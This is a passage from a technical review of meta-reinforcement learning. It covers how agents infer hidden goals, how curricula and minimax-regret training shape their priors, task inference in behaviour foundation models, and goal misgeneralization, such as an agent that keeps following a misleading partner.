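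This proved difficult for an RL² agent. On the most varied set of tasks, its return was still well below the best possible after a trillion steps of training. The researchers then trained the agent with all of the rules but without some types of goal, and tested it on the missing types. It did much worse on these than on the types it had trained on, even in the simplest set of tasks, where the agent can reach the goal without triggering any rule. An agent's prior may therefore cover a broad range of dynamics but only a narrow range of goals.

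In a separate experiment with fewer training tasks, the researchers also told an agent its goal and rules. This agent could solve new tasks with simple rules, but it scored near zero on the hardest fifth of the new tasks. So hidden goals are only part of the difficulty, though the two experiments differ too much to measure how large a part.

Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained an agent called ULEE for these grid worlds without using the designers' goals. ULEE also doesn't receive a description of its goal. Pappalardo argues that such descriptions are of little use when the goal is unknown, when nobody has a suitable way to encode it, or when the encoding is too unlike those in training for the agent to interpret.

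During training, a second agent explores each world first and collects candidate goals from the states it reaches. A third network predicts how difficult each candidate would be for the main agent, where

difficulty = 1 − success rate in the last K episodes

The early episodes don't count toward a goal's difficulty, so a goal isn't rated difficult merely because the agent needs a few attempts to discover it. The training program then picks a goal of intermediate difficulty, and the main agent has to infer the goal from its rewards. Pappalardo reports that this training improved exploration and adaptation in tasks with new goals, dynamics and maps, compared with training from scratch and with other ways of choosing goals.

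ULEE's prior over goals still reflects a design decision. By default, the program defines a goal by how many objects of each kind are on the grid. Turning a pyramid and a square into a circle changes these counts, but standing next to the pyramid doesn't, so training never sets that as a goal. Pappalardo acknowledges that this definition assumes which behaviour is worth learning.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains agents in these grid worlds without telling them the goal or the rules. The agent sees a small area in front of it and gets one reward at the end of an episode if it has met the goal. The researchers can still use the simulator's record of the goal to compute the exact sequence of subgoals for each task, which they turn into text for the network to learn from. This text helps the agent during training, but the agent still has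 to infer the goal when it acts.

All of these agents have to work out which of a limited range of goals applies. The ranges come from designers or from what is easy to compute, not from a record of what people ask for. In XLand, for instance, the reward depends only on the stated condition, so destroying other objects doesn't reduce it unless the player needs them. A person who asks for a black cube would usually mind if everything else in the room disappeared, but nothing in AdA's training would teach it this.

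### Would a person infer the same thing?

Even if training tasks follow rules that people find natural, an agent may not learn those rules. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), using a game played on a seven-by-seven board of red and blue tiles. The game starts with one red tile showing and the rest hidden. The player uncovers tiles one at a time, and has to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

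A short set of rules placed the red tiles in chains, trees or loops. A chain, for example, extends from the first tile in a straight line. The researchers then made a second set of boards with similar statistics but without the rules. They trained a network to predict each tile's colour from all the others, then started with random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile according to the network's prediction. The two sets didn't differ significantly in the balance of red and blue or in how often nearby tiles matched.

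The meta-RL agents were recurrent networks. One trained for a million episodes on the rule-based boards and another for a million on the matched boards. The human players had no training on either. Each group had 25 people, and each person played 24 boards.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the matched ones, while the agents did better on the matched boards. In one example, people who had recognised a chain uncovered only tiles along its line, but agents kept trying tiles beside it. On rule-based boards, people's success rate was higher in the second half of a game, as expected if they first worked out the shape and then followed it, whereas the agents' success rate fell. On the matched boards, the agents improved during a game and the people didn't.

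Some of the matched boards happened to follow the rules by chance. People did significantly better on these than on the other matched boards, whereas the agents did about equally well on both. This suggests that people recognised the shapes wherever they appeared, while the agents relied on statistical patterns.

To test whether the agents were simply worse players, Kumar and colleagues gave the network a convolutional layer, which makes it easier to learn relations between neighbouring tiles. The new agent beat people on the matched boards but still lost to them on the rule-based ones.

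The training distribution alone can't explain the agents' prior. All the training boards for the rule-based game followed the rules, and a Bayes-optimal agent for that distribution would have used them. People scored higher than the agents, which had learned a different inference procedure that worked fairly well but missed the regularity people noticed.

However, the comparison favoured people in one respect. Kumar and colleagues adapted their rules from a model of how people discover structure, so people probably already expected the shapes. The networks were also small. The researchers suggest that other architectures or much richer training worlds might produce agents that use such rules.

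When a goal is ambiguous, adding tasks may not be enough to make an agent choose as a person would. The designers would need tasks in which goals occur about as often as they do among people, and XLand's generator, which picks goals evenly from a list, wasn't built to provide that. The network would also have to learn the regularities that people rely on, and Kumar and colleagues found a case in which this failed.

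### How a curriculum changes the prior

A training program that generates tasks at random wastes much of its time on tasks that are too easy or too hard. Many programs therefore use a *curriculum*, which selects tasks that the agent can learn from at its current level. This also changes the agent's prior. If the generator produces task M with probability p(M), and the curriculum gives it a weight w(M), the agent trains on the distribution

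p′(M) ∝ p(M) × w(M)

The odds between two tasks that fit the same evidence therefore change by the ratio of their weights.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between two places, A and B. The right choice earns 1, the wrong one earns 0 and a test subtracts 0.2. Suppose the generator puts the reward at A in 95% of tasks. An agent trained on this mix should go straight to A and earn 0.95 on average. Now suppose a curriculum gives tasks with the reward at B ten times the weight, because the agent keeps failing them. The odds in favour of A fall from 19:1 to 19:10, a probability of about 0.66, so the agent should now test first and earn 0.8.

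If deployment follows the generator's original mix, the curriculum lowers the agent's average reward from 0.95 to 0.8. But if a wrong choice at deployment loses 10, going straight to A earns only 0.45 on average, while testing still earns 0.8. Whether the altered prior helps depends on which tasks the agent will meet and how much its mistakes matter.

AdA's curriculum was highly selective. The final single-player agent learned only from an archive of 1,000 tasks, which the program kept updating from the pool of 25 billion. The program used the errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward to estimate how much AdA could still improve on a task. New tasks with larger errors replaced the archived tasks with the smallest errors. The program used only errors from the last episode in each task, because an agent predicts poorly while it is still exploring.

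This worked much better than drawing tasks evenly from the pool. It also beat a simpler filter, which ran AdA on each task ten times and rejected the task if AdA did well too often or if AdA's scores hardly varied. Both methods began with simple tasks and moved to more complex ones as AdA improved. AdA's effective prior therefore always differed from the generator's distribution, and it changed throughout training.

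This kind of selection can make rare tasks more common, but only if the agent sometimes makes progress on them. Suppose the pool contains a few tasks like Spacer Tool. If AdA fails every attempt and predicts that it will, its scores don't vary and its predictions are accurate, so neither method would select the task. Similarly, in the key game, the model learned nothing from a group of attempts if all of them failed. A curriculum can therefore leave a gap in the prior even when the generator produces tasks that could fill it.

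### Training against the worst case

Instead of looking for tasks where an agent's predictions are poor, a curriculum can look for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This shortfall is called *regret*. For a policy π in level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels.

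Their two theorems concern distinguishing levels, in which an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still lose more than C of the intended return, on a scale from 0 to 1. These make up a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels. In all other levels, pursuing the wrong goal also achieves the best return on the intended one.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training that stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly at deployment and loses more than β × C of the intended return. Suppose 1% of training levels (α) and 90% of deployment levels (β) distinguish the goals, and C is 0.5. An agent could come within 0.01 of the best return in training and then fall short by more than 0.45 at deployment. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which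 depends on what the network tends to learn.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return at deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is easiest to see when the agent can observe the whole level, including where the cheese is. A perfect agent then has zero regret in every level, so one within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε even in its worst level, and its average regret can't exceed ε in any mix. The agent in the previous example isn't within a small ε of the optimum, because an adversary could choose only levels in which it loses more than 0.5.

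An adversary that seeks high regret has no reason to choose mazes in which walls block the way to the cheese, because every agent scores zero there and regret is therefore also zero. An adversary that sought the lowest return might choose these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them about where to go.

If the agent can't observe everything, some regret may be unavoidable. In the two-place task, the agent doesn't know where the reward is, and its best worst-case strategy is to test first and accept a regret of 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens to allow for this regret. The weaker guarantee matters for meta-learned agents because they nearly always start without knowing their task. If one task has an unavoidable regret of 0.2, an agent could lose up to 0.2 by pursuing the wrong goal in other tasks without increasing its worst-case regret.

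### Where regret-based training still failed

The experiments used three maze games with a mouse. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In the second, it may learn to go to a dish, because the cheese is usually on one. In the third, the mouse earns reward by opening chests with keys it collects. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use.

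The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared ordinary training with two adversaries. One stored high-regret levels and replayed them, much as AdA's curriculum did. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changed stored levels to produce similar ones. Each adversary either calculated regret exactly, with a program that solved the maze, or estimated it by subtracting the agent's current average return on a level from its highest return so far on that level.

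When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based versions produced the intended goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some needed even fewer. Ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. In nearly every case, the adversaries raised the share of distinguishing levels well above that in the original mix.

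The exception was the game with keys and chests, where neither adversary did so when it had to estimate regret, and ACCEL even did worse than ordinary training. The test-like levels have few chests, so the mouse rarely achieves a high return by luck. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one each time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. The adversary then chooses other levels, and ACCEL amplifies the mistake by copying them. Exact regret avoids this problem, but designers can rarely calculate the best possible return in a realistic task.

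The other failures occurred when distinguishing levels were too rare. An adversary that only replays levels can't use one it has never drawn. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, such as moving the cheese, ACCEL could produce the intended goal even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, but the designers still had to provide a way to reach those levels.

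These agents had no memory and could see where the cheese was, so the experiments concern training ambiguity, not an agent's ability to infer a hidden goal from its context. An adversary could similarly choose whole tasks for a meta-learned agent, including some where the reward moves with the red ball when someone moves it. The agent would then have to learn to check what the reward depends on.

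### When no training level separates the goals

If every available level has the coin at the far right, an agent that gets the coin and an agent that runs to the right both have zero regret, so no adversary can favour one over the other. The designers can instead train a system to propose several reward functions that fit the training data, and choose among them later.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe two agents trained on the game of the same name. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. Their own agent, ACE, also learned from such levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It received no reward in these levels and recorded only the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared the recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward,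 one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

Aligned AI developed the algorithm, which is proprietary, and was also responsible for the test. Armstrong and colleagues relate the algorithm to published methods that train several models on the same data and push them to rely on different features. One such method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs and penalises related predictions across those outputs on new, unlabelled data. This addresses a weakness of simply training 20 similar agents, which might all learn to run to the right.

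The researchers used the two hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two rewards. In the other version, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the hypotheses rated highly, and picked the one that showed success. That answer is a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 further levels:

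| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The first row serves as a baseline because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. The standard agent beat this baseline by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because it avoids monsters and holes. ACE beat the baseline by 16.2 points after the person's answer. It also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, which is better evidence of its goal than the score alone.

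ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on the true reward with coins in random places, so it can't show how many of these failures came from a poor hypothesis and how many from a lack of skill. ACE also needed further training in the new levels, whereas a meta-learned agent has to adapt with fixed weights.

Averaging the hypotheses amounts to treating both goals as equally likely, and asking the person resolves the ambiguity. A meta-learned agent could learn to do either within its memory, but only if some of its training tasks rewarded the coin and others rewarded reaching the end. Someone would have to think of both goals first, or use an algorithm like Armstrong's to propose them.

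Such an algorithm can help only if the intended goal is among its proposals. A coin and a wall suggest two obvious goals, but a robot chef's training data might fit thousands. The algorithm also needs recordings of situations in which the candidate goals differ. If the coin had been at the far right in all 50 new levels, both goals would have fitted every recording equally well, and nothing in them would have led the algorithm to separate the two.

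## Rewards unlike any seen in training

Armstrong's algorithm could offer a person only the goals that its recordings suggested. A meta-learned agent is similarly limited when its learned prior assigns the true goal zero probability, because no evidence can raise that probability. If no task in the prior could have produced the evidence, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. The agent's network still outputs an action, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from its training.

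### A walker trained on one reward

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated two-legged walker. They generated 10,000 variations with different torsos, feet, joints, motors and ground friction. The agent couldn't observe which variation it was in and had two episodes to adapt. Every training task used the same reward, which was highest when the walker was upright, with its torso above 1.2 metres, and moved forward at 1 metre per second or faster.

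The researchers then tested agents on new bodies with six rewards. One was the walking reward from training, and two were similar rewards for standing and running. The other three rewarded behaviour that training had never encouraged: walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch. An ordinary meta-RL agent failed to follow any of these three.

The rewards clearly indicated that the goal had changed. For a walker at normal height, the backward reward is 0 when it moves forward at 1 metre per second, 0.5 when it stands still and 1 when it moves backward at that speed, so an agent that walks forward would do better just by stopping. But in training, a low reward had always meant that the agent was walking badly, so the network had learned no reason to treat it as evidence of a new goal.

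In a second experiment, the agent is a point that starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1. A hidden goal lies on the circumference, and a hidden wind pushes the agent at every step. The reward is e^(−d) at distance d from the goal, plus 1 inside a small disk around the goal. Training used many goals, covering all of the circle except the upper-left quarter.

Each reward outside the disk gives the distance to the goal, so rewards at three points that aren't in a line fix its position. Suppose the goal is in the middle of the missing quarter and the agent moves straight up by 0.5. Its reward rises from 0.37 to 0.48. A goal at the mirror-image point in the upper right would have produced the same two rewards, and of the two goals, only that one has any weight in the prior. A Bayes-optimal agent for the training distribution would therefore head to the upper right with complete confidence.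 Its reward would fall as it moved, giving a sequence of rewards that no training task could produce.

The training goals covered three quarters of a circle. On goals in the remaining quarter, the ordinary meta-RL agent did significantly worse than a hybrid agent that Grigsby and colleagues built. The training range was fairly wide, with a half-angle of 135°, which was enough for Goddard and colleagues' transformers to generalise, though those models didn't have to gather their own evidence.

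### Fitting a goal to the rewards

The hybrid borrows its second form of inference from *behaviour foundation models* (BFMs). A BFM trains without any rewards and doesn't need examples of the goals it will later pursue. It starts from *features*, a function φ that turns each state into a list of numbers, often about 50. Any list of weights z of the same length then defines a reward function:

r_z(s) = φ(s) · z = z₁φ₁(s) + z₂φ₂(s) + …

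During training, the system draws many such lists and trains one network, which takes z as an input, to act well for each of them. To estimate the value of an action, the system learns the *successor features* ψ(s, a, z), which are the expected discounted sum of the features the agent will encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The value of the action is ψ(s, a, z) · z. Since ψ describes only where the agent will go, the system can learn it from records of states and actions.

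At test time, someone supplies a set of states s_i with their rewards r_i. The agent chooses the weights that minimise

Σ ( r_i − φ(s_i) · z )²

This is ordinary least squares. The resulting z is the *task vector*, and the agent follows the policy it has already learned for that vector. A BFM's designers therefore choose the formula it uses for inference, whereas an RL² agent learns its inference procedure during training and stores it in its weights.

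Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, state that least squares recovers the true reward if that reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the labelled states are enough to determine the weights. The policy for those weights is then optimal, provided that training produced the best policy for each weight vector. In tests on 13 tasks, their best method reached 81% of the performance of an ordinary RL agent trained separately on each task with the same data.

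When the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, least squares finds the closest one that is. Some BFMs learn their features jointly with their predictions of future states and can in theory handle any reward, but only with infinitely many features. The choice of features therefore limits which goals the agent can represent. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that training features only to predict the next state tends to make them more alike, which limits the goals further. They added a penalty that keeps the features diverse.

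A correct task vector helps little if the model hasn't learned a good policy for it. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that when the training data cover the environment poorly, one common type of behavioral foundation model tends to collapse to a few policies that perform poorly on the tasks people care about.

### Ten positions on a line

A small example shows how the closest reward an agent can represent can lead it to the wrong place. The agent stands at one of ten positions, numbered 1 to 10, and at each step can stay put or move one position. Position 5 gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The features are a constant and the position x, so the agent can represent only rewards that are linear in x.

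Suppose the agent has one labelled example from each position. The average position is 5.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5. The least-squares slope is

(5 − 5.5) / 82.5 ≈ −0.006

and the fitted reward is about 0.133 − 0.006x. This is highest at position 1, so the agent goes there and earns nothing. If position 6 paid instead of 5, the slope would be +0.006 and the agent would go to position 10.

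The agent has seen the reward in every state, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't help, but different features might. The table shows the fitted rewards for three sets of features. In the last row, the line is bent into a ring so that position 10 is next to position 1, and the features are the sine and cosine of the agent's angle around the ring.

| Features | Fitted reward at 1 | At 5 | At 10 | Agent goes to |
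|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, x | 0.127 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 1 |
| Constant, x, x² | −0.055 | 0.224 | −0.109 | 5 |
| Sine and cosine, on a ring | −0.162 | 0.200 | −0.200 | 5 |

Adding x² solves this task but not every task of this kind. If the reward is at position 4, the fitted curve peaks at about 4.7 and the agent goes to 5. On the ring, two features are enough for any goal, because the fitted reward is always a wave that peaks at the right position. The fit is still poor, since the fitted reward at position 5 is 0.2 and the true reward is 1. So the agent can find the right goal even when its features can't represent the reward, as long as the fitted reward leads to the same behaviour.

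The ring example comes from Touati and colleagues, who also ran into the line's problem in a maze experiment. The agent's two coordinates fully describe its location, but a weighted sum of them always increases in one direction, so agents with these features couldn't learn to reach goals inside the maze. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) looked for the best features when the reward may not be a weighted sum of them. The same features were best for three broad families of rewards, including single goals, provided the agent stays close to a reference policy.

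### The prior inside least squares

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that least squares has an implicit prior over rewards. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random draw from a bell curve, which Ollivier calls a *white noise* prior. Many different reward functions produce the same task vector. Under this prior, their average is exactly the fitted reward, φ(s) · z, so the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward gives the highest expected return given the task vector.

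Under this prior, rewards in the ten-position example are jagged, and no single goal has a special role. Under a prior in which exactly one position has a reward of 1, the same task vector would identify the goal, because a goal at position g gives a slope of (g − 5.5)/82.5, and a slope of −0.006 can come only from a goal at 5. But the policy attached to this vector walks to position 1. An ideal meta-RL agent trained on single goals at all ten positions would stop at position 5 once it found the reward there.

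A meta-RL agent's prior comes from its training tasks and can be very precise, but it may leave out the true goal. A white-noise prior includes every reward function but ignores most of the regularities of real tasks. Ollivier shows how to train features for other priors, including mixtures of single goals and dense rewards, which might give a BFM a more realistic prior without limiting it to a list of tasks.

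### Getting the order of rewards right

On the line, no choice of weights could have produced a peak at position 5, but in larger models the features often allow a better policy than the one least squares selects. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, trace the problem to the many states with low rewards. Least squares gives every labelled state the same weight, so it may fit thousands of unimportant states well but be wrong about the few that matter.

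They compare the best policy for the true reward r with the best policy for the fitted reward r̂, and prove that

loss in value ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

ΔM is the difference in how often the two policies visit each state, with later visits discounted, and ‖ΔM‖₁ sums its absolute value over all states for the worst starting state. ‖Δr‖∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward. The loss is zero if the fitted reward is exact or if the two policies visit the same states. The largest error is 0.90 on the line, where the agent ends up in the wrong place, and 0.80 on the ring, where the agent loses nothing. Least squares accounts only for the reward error.

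Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and the remainder N, starts from the least-squares vector, and adjusts it to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λR(z)

The sum over G pushes up the lowest fitted rewards among the good states, and the sum over N pushes down the highest among the other states. R(z) keeps the fitted rewards near their least-squares values, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

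On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate with each of the five kinds of features tested, and from 28.7% to 35.1% overall. Two earlier methods that adjust the task vector over 20 more episodes in the task reached 20.8% and 27.7%, no better than least squares. BLS also improved performance on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. With one kind of feature, it succeeded 39.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for an agent trained specifically to reach goals and given the goal directly.

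In one maze, with the number of labelled states held fixed, the success rate of least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500. BLS stayed between 79.6% and 87.7% across all the feature-set sizes tested. The main weakness of BLS is that the link between the order of rewards and the states visited has been observed but not proved. The best λ also depends on the task. Tasks where reward is rare need a small λ, so the designers must already know something about the reward they are asking the agent to infer.

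### Going to look for the reward

These methods start from a set of labelled states, often 10,000 or more. A meta-RL agent has to earn its own evidence. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, put a BFM in the same position. Their method, OpTI-BFM, begins with no labels and updates a least-squares estimate after every step. It also keeps a region C around the estimate that should contain the true task vector with high probability. At each step it follows the policy for

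z = arg max over z of [ max over w in C of w · ψ(s, z) ]

The agent picks the policy with the highest return under the most favourable reward function that still fits the evidence. If the reward is as high as hoped, the agent keeps collecting it. Otherwise, the new observations shrink the set of reward functions that fit the evidence, and the agent tries something else. In a maze with one rewarded cell, the agent explored the whole maze before it settled on that cell.

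Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Within five episodes, it matched a version of the same model that had received 50,000 labelled states. In a variant, the agent requested a reward label only when it expected to learn enough from it. On the easier tasks, the agent then performed equally well with less than a tenth of the labels.

They also prove that the total shortfall over n episodes grows no faster than roughly d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features and a reward that is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. If the reward can deviate from the nearest such sum by up to ζ, the bound gains a term proportional to ζnd. That term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the bound no longer guarantees that the agent approaches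 the best return with more experience.

In the ten-position example, a simpler agent that refits the line after every step and always acts on the latest fit keeps crossing position 5, collecting the reward each time but never stopping there. The slope is negative when the average position in its data is above 5 and positive when it is below. Suppose the agent stands at position 1 with one observation from each position. After two more rewards of zero there, the average falls to 4.75 and the agent moves right. At position 9, the average rises above 5 again and the agent turns back.

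OpTI-BFM is more careful than this agent, but it also uses the features both to choose where to look and to interpret what it finds. When Rupf and colleagues made rewards harder to express, OpTI-BFM's performance seemed to drop slightly more on some tasks than that of the version with independently collected labels.

### Combining the two

Grigsby and colleagues noted that OpTI-BFM allows a fair comparison between a BFM and a meta-RL agent. They tested both on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent has six episodes to find the cell with the highest reward. The cells' labels are scrambled, so an agent that moves to a neighbouring cell appears to jump across the grid. Meta-RL agents generalised well only after training on many scrambled layouts and many reward functions. BFMs could adapt to new rewards in one layout without training on any rewards, but failed when training included several layouts.

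The BFMs failed because they could not infer the dynamics and learned an average policy for all layouts. A simulated humanoid trained under varying wind and gravity failed in the same way. While getting up from the ground, it moved as if wind were blowing from a particular direction and lost its balance. A network that inferred the dynamics from the context reduced a standard measure of the humanoid's tracking error from 132.7 to 121.5.

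*MetaBFM*, the hybrid, uses such a network together with both ways of inferring the goal. Training scores each action by

(1 − α) Q_features + α Q_reward

Q_features is the BFM's value for the current task vector. Q_reward is a separately learned value for a mixture of the task's own reward, with weight β, and a novelty bonus, with weight 1 − β. Both α and β vary during training and are inputs to the policy, so designers can set them later. MetaBFM behaves like an ordinary meta-RL agent when both are 1, fits a task vector to the rewards it observes when both are 0, and explores when α is 1 and β is 0.

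In its meta-RL mode, MetaBFM did about as well as ordinary meta-RL on the walking reward. Its task-vector mode did noticeably worse on that reward but could adapt to all three new rewards, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes used in training. In the wind experiment, MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-RL on the trained quarters of the circle. On the missing quarter, the task-vector mode improved for more than 20 episodes, although training used only three. Grigsby and colleagues suggest this was possible because the goal inference happens in the regression, outside the network's weights.

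The researchers also tested MetaBFM on MetaWorld, a set of 50 kinds of tabletop task for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a door. MetaBFM again performed comparably to ordinary meta-RL on the 45 kinds it trained on, but it failed in both modes on the five held-out kinds. Success stayed near zero no matter how widely the agent sampled task vectors around its estimate, at every setting the researchers tried.

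The researchers tested whether the arm could adapt to any new reward by replacing the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. The task-vector mode improved steadily over many episodes, while the other two modes stayed near chance. But the researchers chose only points close to where the gripper had already gone while exploring, and they had enough compute for only one training run. The result suggests that MetaBFM can infer a new goal if its repertoire contains the necessary behaviour. It doesn't show whether the agent failed the five held-out tasks because the features couldn't express their rewards or because it had never learned the movements.

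Someone also has to choose the mode. A walker in its meta-RL mode may ignore a reward for crouching, and one in its task-vector mode walks worse than it could. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether the task resembles those in training, which is part of what the agent was supposed to infer. Grigsby and colleagues suggest using validation tasks or a rule that sets α and β during deployment, but tested neither.

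### Two ways to get the goal wrong

Given an unfamiliar reward, an ordinary meta-RL agent tends to fall back on a behavior from training. A BFM instead pursues the nearest goal its features can express, which may be one it was never trained to reach, such as position 1 for the agent on the line.

The two errors differ in how much the agent's behaviour changes when the reward does. If someone changes the reward from walking backward to crouching, an agent trained only to walk forward may hardly change its behaviour. A BFM's behaviour is likely to change, because its task vector depends on every reward it observes, though not necessarily in the right direction. An agent's response to a new reward therefore doesn't show that it has understood the reward.

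The BFM's mistake is easier to catch in advance than an RL² agent's, because its designers can calculate the fitted reward in every state and see where it peaks. They can also check how well it fits. On the line, the fitted reward accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in the true reward, which is a warning sign. But on the ring it accounts for only about a fifth, and the agent still goes to the right place, so a poor fit doesn't prove that the goal is wrong. An RL² agent has no explicit fitted reward to inspect, so its designers have to watch what it does.

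The remedies also differ. A meta-RL agent needs training tasks closer to the new goal, and few teams can generate tasks on the scale of AdA's. A BFM needs features that distinguish the new goal from similar ones, and data that include the behaviour the goal requires. The hybrid can draw on both kinds of training, but the five manipulation tasks show that neither may prepare it for a particular goal.

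## Misleading evidence at deployment

An agent can receive clear evidence about its task and still pursue the wrong goal because it interprets the evidence in a way that worked only in training. In one case, an agent learned to follow a guide that was always right, and it kept following the guide when the guide was always wrong.

### A partner that was always right

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres repeatedly in an order that changes from task to task. It receives a reward of 1 for entering a correct sphere and loses 1 for a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns 1.

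The agent isn't told the correct order of the spheres. It can find the order by trial and error or by watching a partner, a scripted bot that always takes the correct route. The correct order also works in reverse, so with n spheres the chance of guessing correctly is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. An agent that follows the partner doesn't have to guess and earns reward from the start.

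The partner disappears at random moments during training and may come back later. An agent that could only follow would earn little reward while the partner was gone, so training favours remembering the route. The agent is an LSTM that receives its own past rewards as input. It is also trained to predict the partner's position, which encourages it to keep track of the partner, but it earns no reward for following.

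With its weights fixed, the trained agent could follow a partner through a new world and then continue alone. In 1,000 trials, the partner demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 tests with each kind of partner, in worlds with five spheres, and the partner never disappeared. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite observing one penalty after another. Its total score was substantially negative, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent usually gets by doing nothing or moving at random.

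The curriculum probably contributed to this. In an early experiment with four spheres in a small, flat world, the agent first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and eventually to find the order by testing possibilities, at which point it no longer needed a partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so their main training made the tasks harder whenever the agent was learning well from its partner. This kept the partner useful, but it also kept the agent from learning to find the order by itself, a skill that would have helped it cope with a bad partner.

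### What the penalties should have shown

A Bayesian agent with the training distribution as its prior would be certain that its partner was right. If the agent followed the partner exactly and still received a penalty, that outcome would be impossible under its prior, so it could not use Bayes' rule to decide whether to keep following.

The trained agent may have had a reason to discount penalties. If it received a penalty during training while the partner was in view, it had presumably entered a wrong sphere by accident, and the best response was to go back to following the partner.

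Suppose one training partner in a million had been unreliable. An ideal agent that followed its partner exactly and received a penalty would know at once that the partner was wrong, because a reliable partner could never have led it to a penalty. It could also use the penalties to find the correct order. With five spheres there are 12 possible orders, counting each order and its reverse as one. A penalty for going from one sphere to another means that they aren't neighbours in the correct order, which leaves six possible orders. If the partner doesn't double back, a second penalty leaves two and a third leaves only the correct order. The agent could then leave its partner and earn 1 at every sphere.

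One objection is that the trained agent may have noticed the problem but been unable to find the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues illustrate four episodes that help to answer this, with the partner's behaviour changing halfway through some of them:

| Partner in the first half | Partner in the second half | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Failed to solve the task |
| Correct | Absent | Continued the correct route alone |
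| Correct | Wrong | Followed the partner into wrong spheres |
| Wrong | Absent | Repeated the wrong route alone |

When a correct partner left halfway, the agent had already stored enough to continue. So when the partner instead stayed and began to go wrong, the agent probably had the correct route in memory but still followed the partner. After a wrong partner left, the agent kept repeating the wrong route, so the partner's presence can't be the only reason it disregarded penalties. These are single episodes, but they agree with the 100 tests against the anti-expert. Even an agent that didn't know the correct order could have limited its penalties by standing still.

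The researchers also found a unit in the network's memory that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. Other units may well track reward, so this doesn't prove that the agent ignores it.

### Whether more varied partners would help

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training with a variety of partners, including some that make mistakes and some that pursue different objectives. The agent could then learn when to follow a partner and when to explore for itself.

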